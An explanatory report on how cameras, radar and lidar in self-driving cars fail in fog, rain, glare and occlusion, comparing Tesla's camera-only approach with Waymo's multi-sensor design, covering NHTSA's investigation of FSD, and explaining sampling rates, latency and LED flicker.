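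Glass lets most of a lidar pulse through and reflects much of the rest in another direction, so the lidar may register only what is behind the pane. Very bright reflectors can create false points where there is no object, because their light scatters inside the sensor. According to *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026), earlier lidars were built to spin to avoid this glare. The paper's method for removing the false points still needs testing in outdoor traffic, where sunlight is stronger.

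Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset, models the return from distance *R* as proportional to exp(−2α*R*), where α describes the fog's density. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5 per cent of its strength. If visibility is 50 m, a return from 50 m has 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 1/400, of its strength in clear air. In the same fog, a return from 100 m has 1/160,000 of its clear-air strength.

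Fog also reflects light, often more strongly than the object behind it, and a lidar usually reports only the strongest one, two or three returns in each direction. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the complete returning signal to measure what this leaves out. They parked cars 10 to 20 m from a lidar, used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between, and collected 7,527 frames. In the densest fog, the car produced the strongest return in only 11.6 per cent of the directions in which it should have appeared, and one of the three strongest in 34.9 per cent. In the lightest fog, it produced one of the three strongest in 87.1 per cent.

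Some of the missing cars were still present in the complete signal, but the sensor's own processing would normally have discarded their returns. Each stage can therefore lose distinctions that later stages cannot recover, and better software can recover these returns only if it receives the complete signal. The experiment used artificial fog and nearby cars, so its percentages do not apply directly to a motorway.

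The spray behind a lorry can return enough lidar light to look like a solid object, and it can hide the lorry's surface.

### Other sensors, and what each kind misses

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off. It can show a person or an animal on a dark road, but debris at the same temperature as the road hardly stands out. Ultrasonic sensors measure distance from the echo of a sound and are useful within a few metres, mainly for parking. The review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that a film of water on the sensor can damp the sound. A microphone can pick up a siren before the fire engine comes into view, though echoes from buildings make the siren's direction uncertain. None of these sensors would reliably detect the debris at 100 m.

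The table shows how the same physics applies to objects that developers may not have anticipated. Its entries describe tendencies, not measured rates, and a particular sensor may perform better or worse.

| Object | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strip of tyre on the road at night** | Tends to miss it: little contrast | Tends to miss it: weak return near the ground | Tends to miss it at a distance: dark and low |
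| **Foam mattress by day** | Registers it | Tends to miss it: foam reflects little | Registers it |
| **Sheet of glass** | Tends to miss it: the background shows through | Return depends on the angle | Tends to miss it: the pulse passes through |
| **Rope across the road** | Tends to miss it at a distance: too thin | Tends to miss it: weak return | Tends to miss it: falls between lines |
| **Lorry lying on its side** | Registers it by day, in an unfamiliar shape | Registers it, but software may discard it as stationary | Registers it |
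| **Deer beside an unlit road** | Tends to miss it outside the headlights | Weak return | Registers it |
| **Wet concrete** | Looks like road | Flat surface returns little | Flat surface, like road |

A second kind of sensor clearly helps with the mattress and the deer, but much less with the rope and the wet concrete, which are difficult for cameras, radar and lidar alike.

### Placement and occlusion

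A sensor's position on the car can matter as much as its type. If a lidar sits 1.9 m above the ground and its lowest line points 25 degrees downwards, that line first reaches the road 4.1 m away. The scan passes over low objects close to the car, so developers add short-range sensors nearer the ground. But these lower sensors are exposed to more spray and dirt, and a parked car can block their view.

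Suppose a car is driving past a parked van, with its sensor 1.5 m to the side of the van's outer edge. A person is standing 1 m beyond the front of the van and 0.5 m in from that edge. The van blocks the sensor's view of the person until the sensor is 3 m short of the van's front corner, when the person is 4 m ahead. If the sensor were half a metre further out, the person would come into view at 5 m. This distance is the same for a camera and a lidar, because both need a clear line of sight. Radar can occasionally pick up a reflection from under or around a vehicle, but developers cannot rely on this.

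Adee and colleagues divided the area around a test car with four roof-mounted lidars into cells of 20 by 10 m and calculated how often the system missed objects in each. In about 20,000 labelled examples, mostly from highways near Stuttgart, the system detected objects better near the car and missed slightly more in front and on the right. The demonstration used one vehicle, so the pattern may not hold for others. A companion paper, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023), gives traffic density as an example of a triggering condition that experts might leave out at first. Dense traffic can cause misses partly by blocking the view, so a test of isolated objects would underestimate how often the system misses objects in such traffic.

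### When two sensors miss the same object

Let *p*A and *p*B be the shares of objects that two sensors miss. If their misses are independent, they both miss *p*A × *p*B. With 1 per cent each, that is one object in 10,000. The general formula has a second term:

P(both miss) = *p*A × *p*B + cov(A, B)

The covariance, cov(A, B), is positive if the two sensors tend to miss the same objects. Suppose that 2 per cent of the objects occur in fog, and that each sensor misses 40 per cent of these and 0.2 per cent of all others. Each still misses about 1 per cent overall. But even if their misses are independent within the fog and within clear air, the share that both miss is

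0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032

This is one object in about 310, or 32 times as many as the simple multiplication suggests.

If fog instead affects only one sensor, darkness affects the other to the same degree, and the two conditions never coincide, the average miss rates stay the same. But the two sensors together now miss only about one object in 28,000, fewer than if their misses were independent. An engineer who knows only the two averages cannot tell which case applies. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen are close to the first case, while a camera and a lidar on a clear night are closer to the second.

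These figures assume that the car responds if either sensor registers the object, so it also responds to the false alarms of both. If it responded only when both did, it would have fewer false alarms but miss up to 2 per cent of objects, more than with one sensor alone. The dispute over camera-only systems is partly about how developers should settle disagreements between sensors.

### Measured performance in rain, fog and snow

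Radar generally works in ordinary rain, but a cloudburst can severely weaken its signal. Smith and colleagues, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, watched fixed targets up to 250 m away with cameras, lidars and radars for about two years, and published detailed results for a few of those days. On the wettest of these few days, rain exceeded 100 mm per hour, with some hail, and the radar return from a target at 175 m fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength. A straight line fitted to the data gives a loss of about 0.16 decibels for each millimetre of rain per hour, so moderate rain of 10 mm per hour would weaken the return by only about 1.6 decibels.

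The camera's results depended more on its housing than on the weather between it and the target. In a later shower of less than 7 mm per hour, droplets on the window at times reduced sharpness more than the earlier downpour had. The heaviest rain fell before sunrise, and darkness hid the target more than the rain did. All three kinds of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain, probably because water remained on their windows and on the targets. A weather report would not reveal this shared cause of failure once the rain had stopped.

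In Smith and colleagues' tests, heavy rain weakened the lidar's returns but increased the number of points on its target. In controlled experiments reported in the review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, however, rain of 45 mm per hour reduced the number of valid points by 45 per cent and the recognition distance by about 30 per cent. Smith and colleagues used highly reflective targets and suggest that wet surfaces scattered more light, which may explain the difference. Their sensors stood still in a grass field, without road spray, so a moving car's sensors would probably perform worse.

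Controlled rain makes tests repeatable but limits the distance they can cover. The sprinklers used for *REHEARSE-3D*, a dataset for studying rain in sensor data, cover up to 112 m at 10 mm per hour but only 56 m at 25 mm per hour. Testing the debris at 100 m in heavy rain would need a longer sprinkler installation.

The same review reports that fog reduces lidar range by about 25 per cent on average, but also that lidar returned no points beyond 20 m when visibility was 50 m. "Fog" is therefore too broad a category for a test result. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, drove a car with two roof lidars towards a stationary car in heavy fog on a closed track. Across six scenarios, the detector first found the other car at distances of 27 to 47 m. With the reaction time and braking used above, a car could stop within 27 m from at most about 55 km/h, and within 47 m from at most about 75 km/h.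 The detector gave no warning that its range had shrunk. It sometimes missed the car altogether, and sometimes reported a patch of fog as an object with its usual confidence scores.

In a comparison by Leitgeb and colleagues on the K-Radar dataset, one lidar detector's average precision (AP) for cars fell from 81.8 in normal weather to 48.8 in fog and 37.2 in heavy snow. Their radar network scored 60.7 in normal weather, 85.4 in fog and 67.6 in heavy snow. Fog does not itself improve radar, and Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the higher scores to differences in where the labelled cars were in each type of weather. The comparison supports using radar in fog and snow, but it cannot show how much range radar keeps.

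A test on synthetic data supports this. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a lidar-camera system scored 33 in fog and a radar-camera system scored 65. Such results depend on how the simulation treats radar. *FogDrive* left its radar data unchanged in fog because a synthetic fog effect would have added an artefact instead of reproducing a real failure.

*RAF* (2026) provides more direct evidence of shared failures. It sorts the 58 recorded sequences in K-Radar by camera visibility, and finds 9 in which snow, rain or fog hid every object from the camera. Two detectors that use only lidar and radar also did worse on these 9 sequences than on those with a clear camera view. One scored 59.0 instead of 77.0, and the other 38.8 instead of 68.8. Traffic may also have differed between the sequences, so the weather may not explain the whole drop.

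When the researchers trained the second detector on all three sensors together, adding the blinded camera lowered its score on the 9 sequences from 38.8 to 25.4, although the camera had helped slightly in clear conditions. They then trained the system to estimate which parts of the image were reliable and give less weight to the rest, which raised the score to 38.4, about the same as without a camera.

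## Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

An extra sensor can make a system worse, as the blinded camera did in *RAF*. Tesla gives a similar reason for driving with cameras alone. Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar together. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes nearly two decades of agreement that different kinds of sensor can compensate for each other's weaknesses, and dates Tesla's break with this view to 2016. A wrong choice of sensors is hard to undo because a company can update its cars' software overnight but can't replace their sensors that quickly.

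### The case for cameras alone

The argument for using cameras alone is that people drive by sight, so sight must carry enough information for driving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made this argument in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He wrote that because humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and silicon neural networks are the only way to a general solution. Road authorities also design signs and lane markings for the eye. On this view, when a car fails to detect a mattress, the software is usually at fault. A February 2026 post on Sawyer Merritt's account, which the financial site Finviz reproduced, called self-driving "not a sensor problem" but an AI problem, since the cameras already capture enough information.

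Musk also argues that a second kind of sensor adds errors. For example, a radar may pick up a strong return from a bridge while the camera shows a clear road. The car brakes unnecessarily if the software acts on the radar signal, but the money spent on radar is wasted if the software always follows the camera. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, Musk wrote that safety would be more probable with pure vision than with vision and radar. Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. It also switched off the radar in older cars.

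Price is another argument for using cameras alone. In 2019, Musk dismissed lidars as "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" (Fortune, 2025). A cheaper car attracts more buyers, and a larger fleet meets more rare events from which the software can learn. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quotes a Tesla post that makes this point about fleet size. According to the post, Tesla's cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so its driving system can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

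NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla claimed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare.

### The case for several kinds of sensor

CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) reports on a 2026 talk by Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, at Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. Dolgov accepted the example of human drivers and called cameras a reasonable choice for roughly matching a person, or for a driver-assistance product. But he said that for a company that wants full autonomy and far better safety than human drivers, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

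A simple model shows what this means. Let a system's perception failures per million miles be

F(*n*) = *L* / 2^*n* + *F*₀

where *n* is the number of times the developers have doubled their training data, *L* is the rate of failures that training can remove, and *F*₀ is the rate that remains because the readings do not contain the necessary information. Suppose *L* is 100 for two systems, while *F*₀ is 2 with cameras alone and 0.2 with several kinds of sensor. At the start, the systems fail 102 and 100.2 times per million miles, which is practically the same. After ten doublings, they fail 2.1 and 0.3 times, and the camera-only system can hardly improve further.

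A company that compared sensors early in development could therefore reasonably conclude that the extra ones were not worth their price. But the argument establishes only that a floor exists, not how high it is. If the floor for cameras is already below the rate the public will accept, Dolgov's objection is much weaker.

He also rejects the idea that lidar and radar are merely backups. According to Carscoops (2026), Waymo processes the data from each kind of sensor separately and then fuses the results into one picture. Sequoia's published talk *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* describes a Waymo car that detected a pedestrian behind a city bus from lidar returns off the pedestrian's feet. A person would probably have missed this, but the case is weaker evidence against cameras, since a camera in the same place would also have had a line of sight to the feet. The lidar's advantage would have been measuring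 distance directly in a dark gap where a camera has little contrast.

### Whether human vision proves enough

Human driving proves that eyes and a human brain can together reach human safety, but not that a particular set of cameras and a computer can. A person with normal eyesight resolves about one-sixtieth of a degree, equivalent to roughly 60 pixels per degree. That is nearly twice the resolution of the wide camera in the debris example, which has 32 pixels per degree. A narrow camera with 144 pixels per degree resolves finer detail than the eye, but only over a small part of the view. People can also lower a sun visor or move their heads to look past dirt on the windscreen.

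Unlike a human driver, a camera-only system can watch every direction at once and never gets tired. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 crashes human drivers have, 90 come from inattention, drink or bad judgement, and 10 from hazards that no eye could have spotted in time. A camera-only system that made none of the drivers' mistakes would be ten times as safe as people. Making it 20 times as safe would require better sensing or lower speeds. Much of the dispute over whether cameras are enough therefore depends on the actual proportions.

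Driving more slowly is a serious option, because a car that can see 30 metres in fog can still drive safely if it can stop within 30 metres. A Tesla software release in November 2026 adjusted how the company's cars choose their speed in bad weather, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese motoring article that its publisher labels as AI-generated from public information. Slowing down makes trips longer and can surprise drivers behind, and it works only if the car detects that it can no longer see as far.

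Dolgov's concession about assistance products covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla sells to car owners and which requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to intervene. The concession does not cover Tesla's robotaxi, the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal that a passenger could use if the system missed an object. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026.

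### Weighing a doubtful sensor

In principle, adding a sensor cannot make perception worse, because the best possible program could always ignore it. In practice, a program may not be able to determine when to ignore it. To decide, it can start from how often each sensor gives a certain reading with and without an obstacle present.

Suppose, as before, that one stretch of road in 10,000 has an obstacle on it. An ordinary radar reports something on 90 per cent of those stretches, but also on 1.8 per cent of the empty ones, because of bridges and drain covers. Its report therefore multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 90/1.8, or 50, which raises them to about 1 to 200. A radar with finer resolution also reports something on 90 per cent of the stretches with an obstacle, but on only 0.018 per cent of the empty ones. Its report multiplies the odds by 5,000, which raises them to about 1 to 2.

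Meanwhile the camera shows nothing. In clear air it misses 1 per cent of obstacles, so an empty image divides the odds by about 100. In fog it misses 90 per cent, and an empty image multiplies the odds by about 0.9, which hardly changes them. If the two sensors' errors are otherwise independent, the odds that there really is an obstacle are:

| Radar reports an object, camera shows none | Clear air | Fog |
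|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary radar** | 1 to 20,000 | 1 to 222 |
| **Finer radar** | 1 to 200 | 1 to 2.2 |

With the ordinary radar, a car should not brake hard in either case, so Musk's complaint about noise was reasonable for poor radar. With the finer radar in fog, the probability of an obstacle is about 31 per cent, and the car should brake. Musk conceded in messages to Electrek that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek replies that high-resolution imaging radar is now widespread, so this part of the camera-only case seems out of date.

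The calculation's weak point is that the program must detect the fog. If it used the clear-air figure by mistake, it would put the odds at 1 to 200 instead of 1 to 2.2, and the car would drive on. Fusion therefore requires estimating how reliable each sensor is at the moment, rather than choosing which one to trust. *RAF* offers one way to make these estimates. Dolgov himself acknowledges that more sensors add complexity.

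### What photon counts can recover

A camera chip may record 4,096 levels of brightness, which ordinary processing compresses into a picture with 256. If the compression is uniform, each level in the picture stands for 16 levels on the chip. Debris with a reading of 2,000 and road with a reading of 2,010 then get the same value, and no later program can tell them apart. A network that receives the original readings can average them over several pixels and find the difference. This advantage is probably what Tesla means by photon counting.

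But glare also degrades the readings before any processing. Raw readings cannot restore saturated pixels, and light scattered in the lens adds noise to the others. Suppose a pixel viewing the road collects 10,000 photons and one viewing the debris collects 9,500. The difference of 500 is five times the random noise of about 100. If scattering adds 90,000 photons to each pixel, the difference is still 500, but the noise rises to about 316, so the difference is only 1.6 times the noise.

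Raw readings can therefore reduce the effect of glare, but "eliminates" is too strong unless Tesla has also changed the lenses or the chips. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

### More miles or more information per mile

A large fleet with cheap sensors encounters more rare situations than a small fleet with better sensors, but captures less information about each one. The following numbers are invented to show how these two effects combine.

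In a hypothetical year, a camera-only fleet of a million cars drives 10,000 miles per car, or 10 billion miles in total. A fleet of 5,000 cars with several kinds of sensor drives 60,000 miles per car, or 300 million in total. Two kinds of unanticipated situation each occur once per 10 million miles. One is a disco ball on the road by day, which both fleets' sensors register in time in 99 per cent of cases. The other is a loose horse on an unlit road, which the cameras register in time in 20 per cent of cases and the combined sensors in 97 per cent.

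Registering an object is not enough, because the software must also learn to recognise it. Suppose that after *k* registered examples, it recognises a fraction *k*/(*k* + 50) of the objects it registers. The camera fleet meets 1,000 horses in the year and registers 200 of them, so its software then recognises 200/250, or 80 per cent, of the horses it registers. Its coverage of this type is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. The other entries follow in the same way:

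| Sensors and miles of training data | Disco ball by day | Horse on an unlit road |
|---|---|---|
| **Cameras, 10 billion** | 94% | 16% |
| **Several kinds, 300 million** | 37% | 36% |
| **Several kinds, 3 billion** | 85% | 83% |
| **Cameras, unlimited** | 99% | 20% |
| **Several kinds, unlimited** | 99% | 97% |

In the first year, the camera fleet averages 55 per cent, against 36 per cent for the fleet with several kinds of sensor. It would lose this lead only if about three-quarters or more of the unanticipated situations were ones that cameras register badly. Once the other fleet has ten times as much data, that threshold falls to about 12 per cent. Even with unlimited data, the camera fleet cannot average more than 60 per cent. The number of miles driven matters most early on, but the information collected per mile limits a system's eventual performance.

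The table assumes that developers obtain a recording of every encounter. If the camera fleet's cars saved only one encounter in 100, its figures would drop to 16 per cent for the disco ball and less than 1 per cent for the horse. Private cars have limited storage and bandwidth, which could easily cancel a fleet's advantage in size.

Tesla says its cars drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. Electrek (2026) puts Waymo's total at 220 million driverless miles, which Tesla's cars would cover in about 26 hours. But Tesla's figure is for its whole global fleet, much of which is driven by people.

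Even this distance, about 75 billion miles a year, does not justify the phrase "no matter how rare". In Koopman's hypothetical case with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each kind occurs once per 100 billion miles, so the fleet would still have missed about 47,000 kinds after a year. Nearly all the others would have appeared only once or twice, which is very little to learn from.

### What makers chose, and what lidar costs

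Tesla's consumer cars and robotaxis still rely on cameras, while Waymo's vehicles still combine cameras, lidar and radar, each covering 360 degrees, as Dolgov explained on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Most large Chinese carmakers also combine sensors and treat lidar as a safety backup, according to 试驾备忘录. The article reports that the price of a lidar has fallen to the order of 1,000 yuan (roughly 140 US dollars), and that some cars costing about 100,000 yuan now have one. It also reports that the suppliers Huawei, Hesai and RoboSense released lidars with more scanning lines in 2026.

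These prices exclude the computing power and engineering needed to use a lidar, and a robotaxi with several long-range lidars costs more to equip than a family car with one. Still, the fall in price undermines the trade-off between fleet size and information, which assumed that better sensors meant far fewer cars. Suppose a lidar and its installation add 3,000 yuan, or 3 per cent, to the price of a 100,000-yuan car and reduce the number of buyers by 6 per cent. The million-car fleet would then drive 9.4 billion miles instead of 10 billion. If the lidar let the fleet register objects as well as the combined sensors above, its coverage after a year would be 94 per cent for the disco ball and 92 per cent for the horse.

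At these prices, cost is a weak reason to leave out lidar. Tesla's remaining reasons are that data from different sensors is hard to combine and that it believes cameras provide enough information. It also has millions of cars on the road without radar or lidar, and would have to decide what to do with them if it adopted either sensor.

### The US investigation of Tesla

NHTSA is investigating how FSD behaves when its cameras lose visibility. After four reported crashes, it opened a Preliminary Evaluation (PE24031) of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an Engineering Analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An Engineering Analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

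NHTSA alleges a defect in FSD's degradation detection, the system's check on whether its cameras still work well enough, rather than in the absence of radar. It says this check fails to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In the document that opened the second stage, NHTSA lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In those it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and dust or other airborne obscurants, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in all of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

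The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also suspected that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had led to under-reporting of such crashes.

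On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the first stage. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of a vision-only system, and asked for all related internal messages, supporting reports and test records. The agency also asked what each kind of sensor has contributed to FSD since 2020, and how far away the system can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. In another request, it asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its sound.

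Electrek concludes that "Radar Saves Us" almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things that cameras miss. This is a plausible guess, but the contents are not public. The title would also fit a proposal that Tesla's engineers later rejected, or a collection of individual cases with no count of the false alarms that radar caused.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but a week earlier the company asked for more time on eight requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and individual crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for these to 23 September. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the answers. On 5 December 2026, 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation without mentioning a reply, a recall or the case being closed.

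The crashes are good evidence that a camera-only assistance system has failed in conditions that impair cameras, but weaker evidence that radar would have prevented them. Radar works well in fog and dust, but its software may discard a stopped vehicle as background. A recall might not answer that question either. Jalopnik points out that Teslas built since the change have no radar to reactivate, and expects another software update instead. An earlier warning could help a driver who is supervising FSD, but not a Cybercab, which would have to slow down or stop by itself.

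### Removing one sensor from the same system

A controlled test would compare two versions of one system that differ in a single sensor. Waymo reported a result of this kind in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that when it trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. This comparison is qualitative, and Waymo has an interest in the result. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants others to adopt would also favour Waymo because of its head start.

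Academic tests give numbers but cover a smaller part of the problem. For example, the *RAF* comparison of one detector with and without a camera measures object detection in recordings, not how often a complete car, which can slow down or look again, would crash.

How researchers remove the sensor also matters. If they switch off the lidar in a system trained to use it, the network receives input unlike any it was trained on and may do worse than a system built for cameras alone. They should train the two versions separately, with the same recordings and the same amount of computing, and then test both on rare objects withheld from training. If the camera-only version misses 2 per cent of these objects and the other misses 1 per cent, testing each version on about 2,300 objects would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The researchers can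 use the same objects for both versions.

That is a small number for a company with a large archive. NHTSA asked Tesla for any validation work in reduced visibility from before or after its 2021 switch to cameras, so Tesla may already have relevant results. But if the software changed at the same time as the sensors, even comparing the same cars before and after the switch would not separate the two effects.

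### Why fleet crash rates cannot settle it

Comparing crash rates for whole fleets does not isolate the effect of their sensors, because the fleets differ in many other ways. FSD has a driver who can prevent a crash or fail to pay attention, and Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin carried safety staff. Waymo's cars have no driver and operate in selected cities. The fleets also differ in their software, maps, sensor cleaning and crash-reporting rules.

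A difference in the roads two fleets drive on can be enough to reverse a comparison of their crash rates. Suppose camera-only cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 3 in cities, and that adding lidar and radar prevents a fifth of crashes in both places. A camera-only fleet that drives 90 per cent of its miles on motorways and the rest in cities has 0.75 crashes per million miles. A multi-sensor fleet that drives only in cities has 2.4, more than three times as many, even though its extra sensors reduce crashes on both kinds of road.

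Companies' own statistics do not solve this problem. In its description of Dolgov's talk, Sequoia calls Waymo 13 times safer than human drivers, but that figure covers the whole service and does not separate the effect of lidar from that of the software or the choice of streets. On the camera-only side, Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in a letter to NHTSA and calls the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

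Individual crashes can be just as hard to interpret. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. Even if FSD was active, the cameras may have captured the police car and the software misinterpreted the images. A system that detected that the driver was asleep might also have prevented the crash.

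Even if two fleets differed only in their sensors, it would still be hard to record enough crashes to compare them. Suppose that 2 per cent of crashes happen because a camera could not register something that radar or lidar would have, and that adding those sensors would prevent all of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that 2 per cent difference in crash rates, researchers would need about 39,000 crashes in each fleet. At one crash per million miles, that means 39 billion miles per fleet, or nearly 180 times Waymo's driverless total.

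## How often the system looks, and how often it records

A vehicle's sensors take readings only at intervals, and engineers work with only some of those readings. Four rates describe this process, and people often confuse them because all four are measured in hertz (Hz), or times per second. The capture rate is how often a sensor takes a reading. The processing rate is how often the perception software produces a new picture of the surroundings. The logging rate is how often the vehicle saves data, and the labelling rate is how often a person or a program marks the objects in a saved recording so that a network can train on it.

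In the public dataset *nuScenes* (2019), the lidar scanned 20 times a second and the cameras took 12 images a second. *CrossLiDAR* (2026), which uses the dataset, adds that the radars ran 13 times a second and that labelled boxes exist for only two moments a second. The 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each therefore contain about 400,000 lidar scans but only 40,000 labelled moments.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset from Waymo, contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, with camera video at 10 Hz and the car's own path at 4 Hz. Experts also rated possible paths for some of the recordings, but only at specific moments. Waymo's cars may log more than the company publishes.

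Processing rates depend on the software and the computer. *High-efficiency sparse convolution operator for event-based cameras* reports that self-driving systems typically process data at only around 30 Hz. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA driving model that reasons in words before it chooses a path. The model takes 99 milliseconds (ms) per decision on a powerful graphics processor, so it makes about ten decisions a second.

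### Between two looks

The table shows what these rates mean for a car travelling at 30 m/s.

| Rate | Distance driven between samples | Samples of an object visible for 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| **Capture:** *nuScenes* lidar, 20 Hz | 1.5 m | 8 |
| **Capture:** *nuScenes* cameras, 12 Hz | 2.5 m | 4 or 5 |
| **Processing:** *Alpamayo-R1*, about 10 Hz | 3 m | about 4 |
| **Logging:** video from Xu and colleagues, 10 Hz | 3 m | about 4 |
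| **Labelling:** *nuScenes* boxes, 2 Hz | 15 m | 1 at most |

An object visible for *T* seconds appears in *T* × *f* samples on average, where *f* is the sampling rate. At 2 Hz, an object visible for 0.4 s appears in an average of 0.8 samples, so one such object in five is never sampled.

A single frame is rarely enough for the live system to act on. If a detector reports a false object in one frame in 1,000, a car that reacted to single frames at 10 Hz would brake for nothing every 100 seconds on average. Trackers therefore often wait for several consistent frames. If a tracker needs five in a row at 10 Hz, up to 0.1 s passes before the first frame and another 0.4 s before the fifth. With 0.1 s to process the fifth frame, a car moving at 30 m/s travels up to 18 m before it can react. An object visible for only 0.4 s appears in four frames, so the tracker never confirms it, even though the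 sensor registered it in all four. At 20 Hz, the same object appears in eight frames and is confirmed.

A detector that misses one frame in ten needs about seven frames on average to make five detections in a row, even if its misses are independent. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, report an extra delay of up to 0.1 to 0.5 s for road users who are partly hidden or poorly lit. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 6.9 m in that time.

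The processing rate also doesn't show how old each frame is by the time the computer finishes processing it. A computer that works on several frames at once can start a new one every 0.1 s and finish each one 0.7 s after starting it. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 703.8 ms per decision for a standard version of NVIDIA's model, now called Alpamayo 1, and 155.4 ms after optimisation. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 21 m during the first delay and 4.7 m during the second.

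Some of the delay comes from the model's design. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model writes separate reasoning for every candidate path, so the delay grows with the number of paths. Sharing one piece of reasoning among the paths and removing unnecessary steps in the software cut the delay by up to 69 per cent.

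### Blur, rolling shutters and flickering lamps

A long exposure blurs moving objects, and faster or closer objects blur more. If a cyclist crosses 10 m ahead at 5 m/s, the 32-pixel-per-degree camera from the debris example blurs the cyclist by about 9 pixels in a 10 ms exposure, which is more than the width of the bicycle's tubes. A 1 ms exposure reduces the blur to about 1 pixel but collects a tenth of the light, which roughly triples the random noise relative to the signal.

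Many camera chips also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. If this takes 20 ms, a lorry that crosses the view at 15 m/s and fills the height of the image moves 30 cm between the first row and the last, so its upright edges appear to lean.

Short exposures can also make a camera miss the light from an LED lamp. Many brake lights, traffic lights and electronic signs switch on and off too fast for people to notice. If a lamp flashes 100 times a second and is lit for 2 ms of each 10 ms cycle, a 1 ms exposure has a 70 per cent chance of falling entirely in the dark part.

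More frames may not help, because a 20 Hz camera takes one image every 50 ms, exactly five cycles of a 100 Hz lamp. If the first exposure misses the light, so do all the others. If the lamp runs at 100.1 Hz instead, the timing drifts slowly, and the lamp looks dark for about 7 seconds out of every 10. A car at 50 km/h travels 97 m in 7 seconds.

Even doubling the frame rate to 40 Hz leaves a 40 per cent chance that a lamp flickering at exactly 100 Hz is dark in every image. At 30 Hz the chance is only 10 per cent, because the exposures fall at three different points in the lamp's cycle instead of two. An exposure longer than 8 ms always catches some of the light. An exposure that long can saturate an ordinary chip in sunlight, so some automotive cameras use less sensitive pixels for it.

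### Clocks that disagree

Sensors that run at different rates rarely take readings at the same moment. *Velocity Driven Vision* (2024) explains that in nuScenes the lidar beam triggers each camera as it sweeps across that camera's view, while the radars run on their own schedule. Even so, a camera takes only 12 images for every 20 lidar scans, so at least 8 scans have no matching image. NVIDIA's *NCore* (2026), a platform for storing such recordings, notes that sensors often capture data without a shared hardware trigger.

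If the radar reading is 50 ms older than the camera image, a car crossing at 15 m/s appears in two places 75 cm apart. For an oncoming car with a closing speed of 60 m/s, the gap is 3 m. The software may treat the two readings as separate objects, or discard one as an error.

When both readings have correct timestamps, the software can move the older one forward by the object's speed multiplied by the time difference. But an object that has just appeared has no track yet from which to estimate its speed. Radar can supply the speed of an oncoming car, but not of one crossing.

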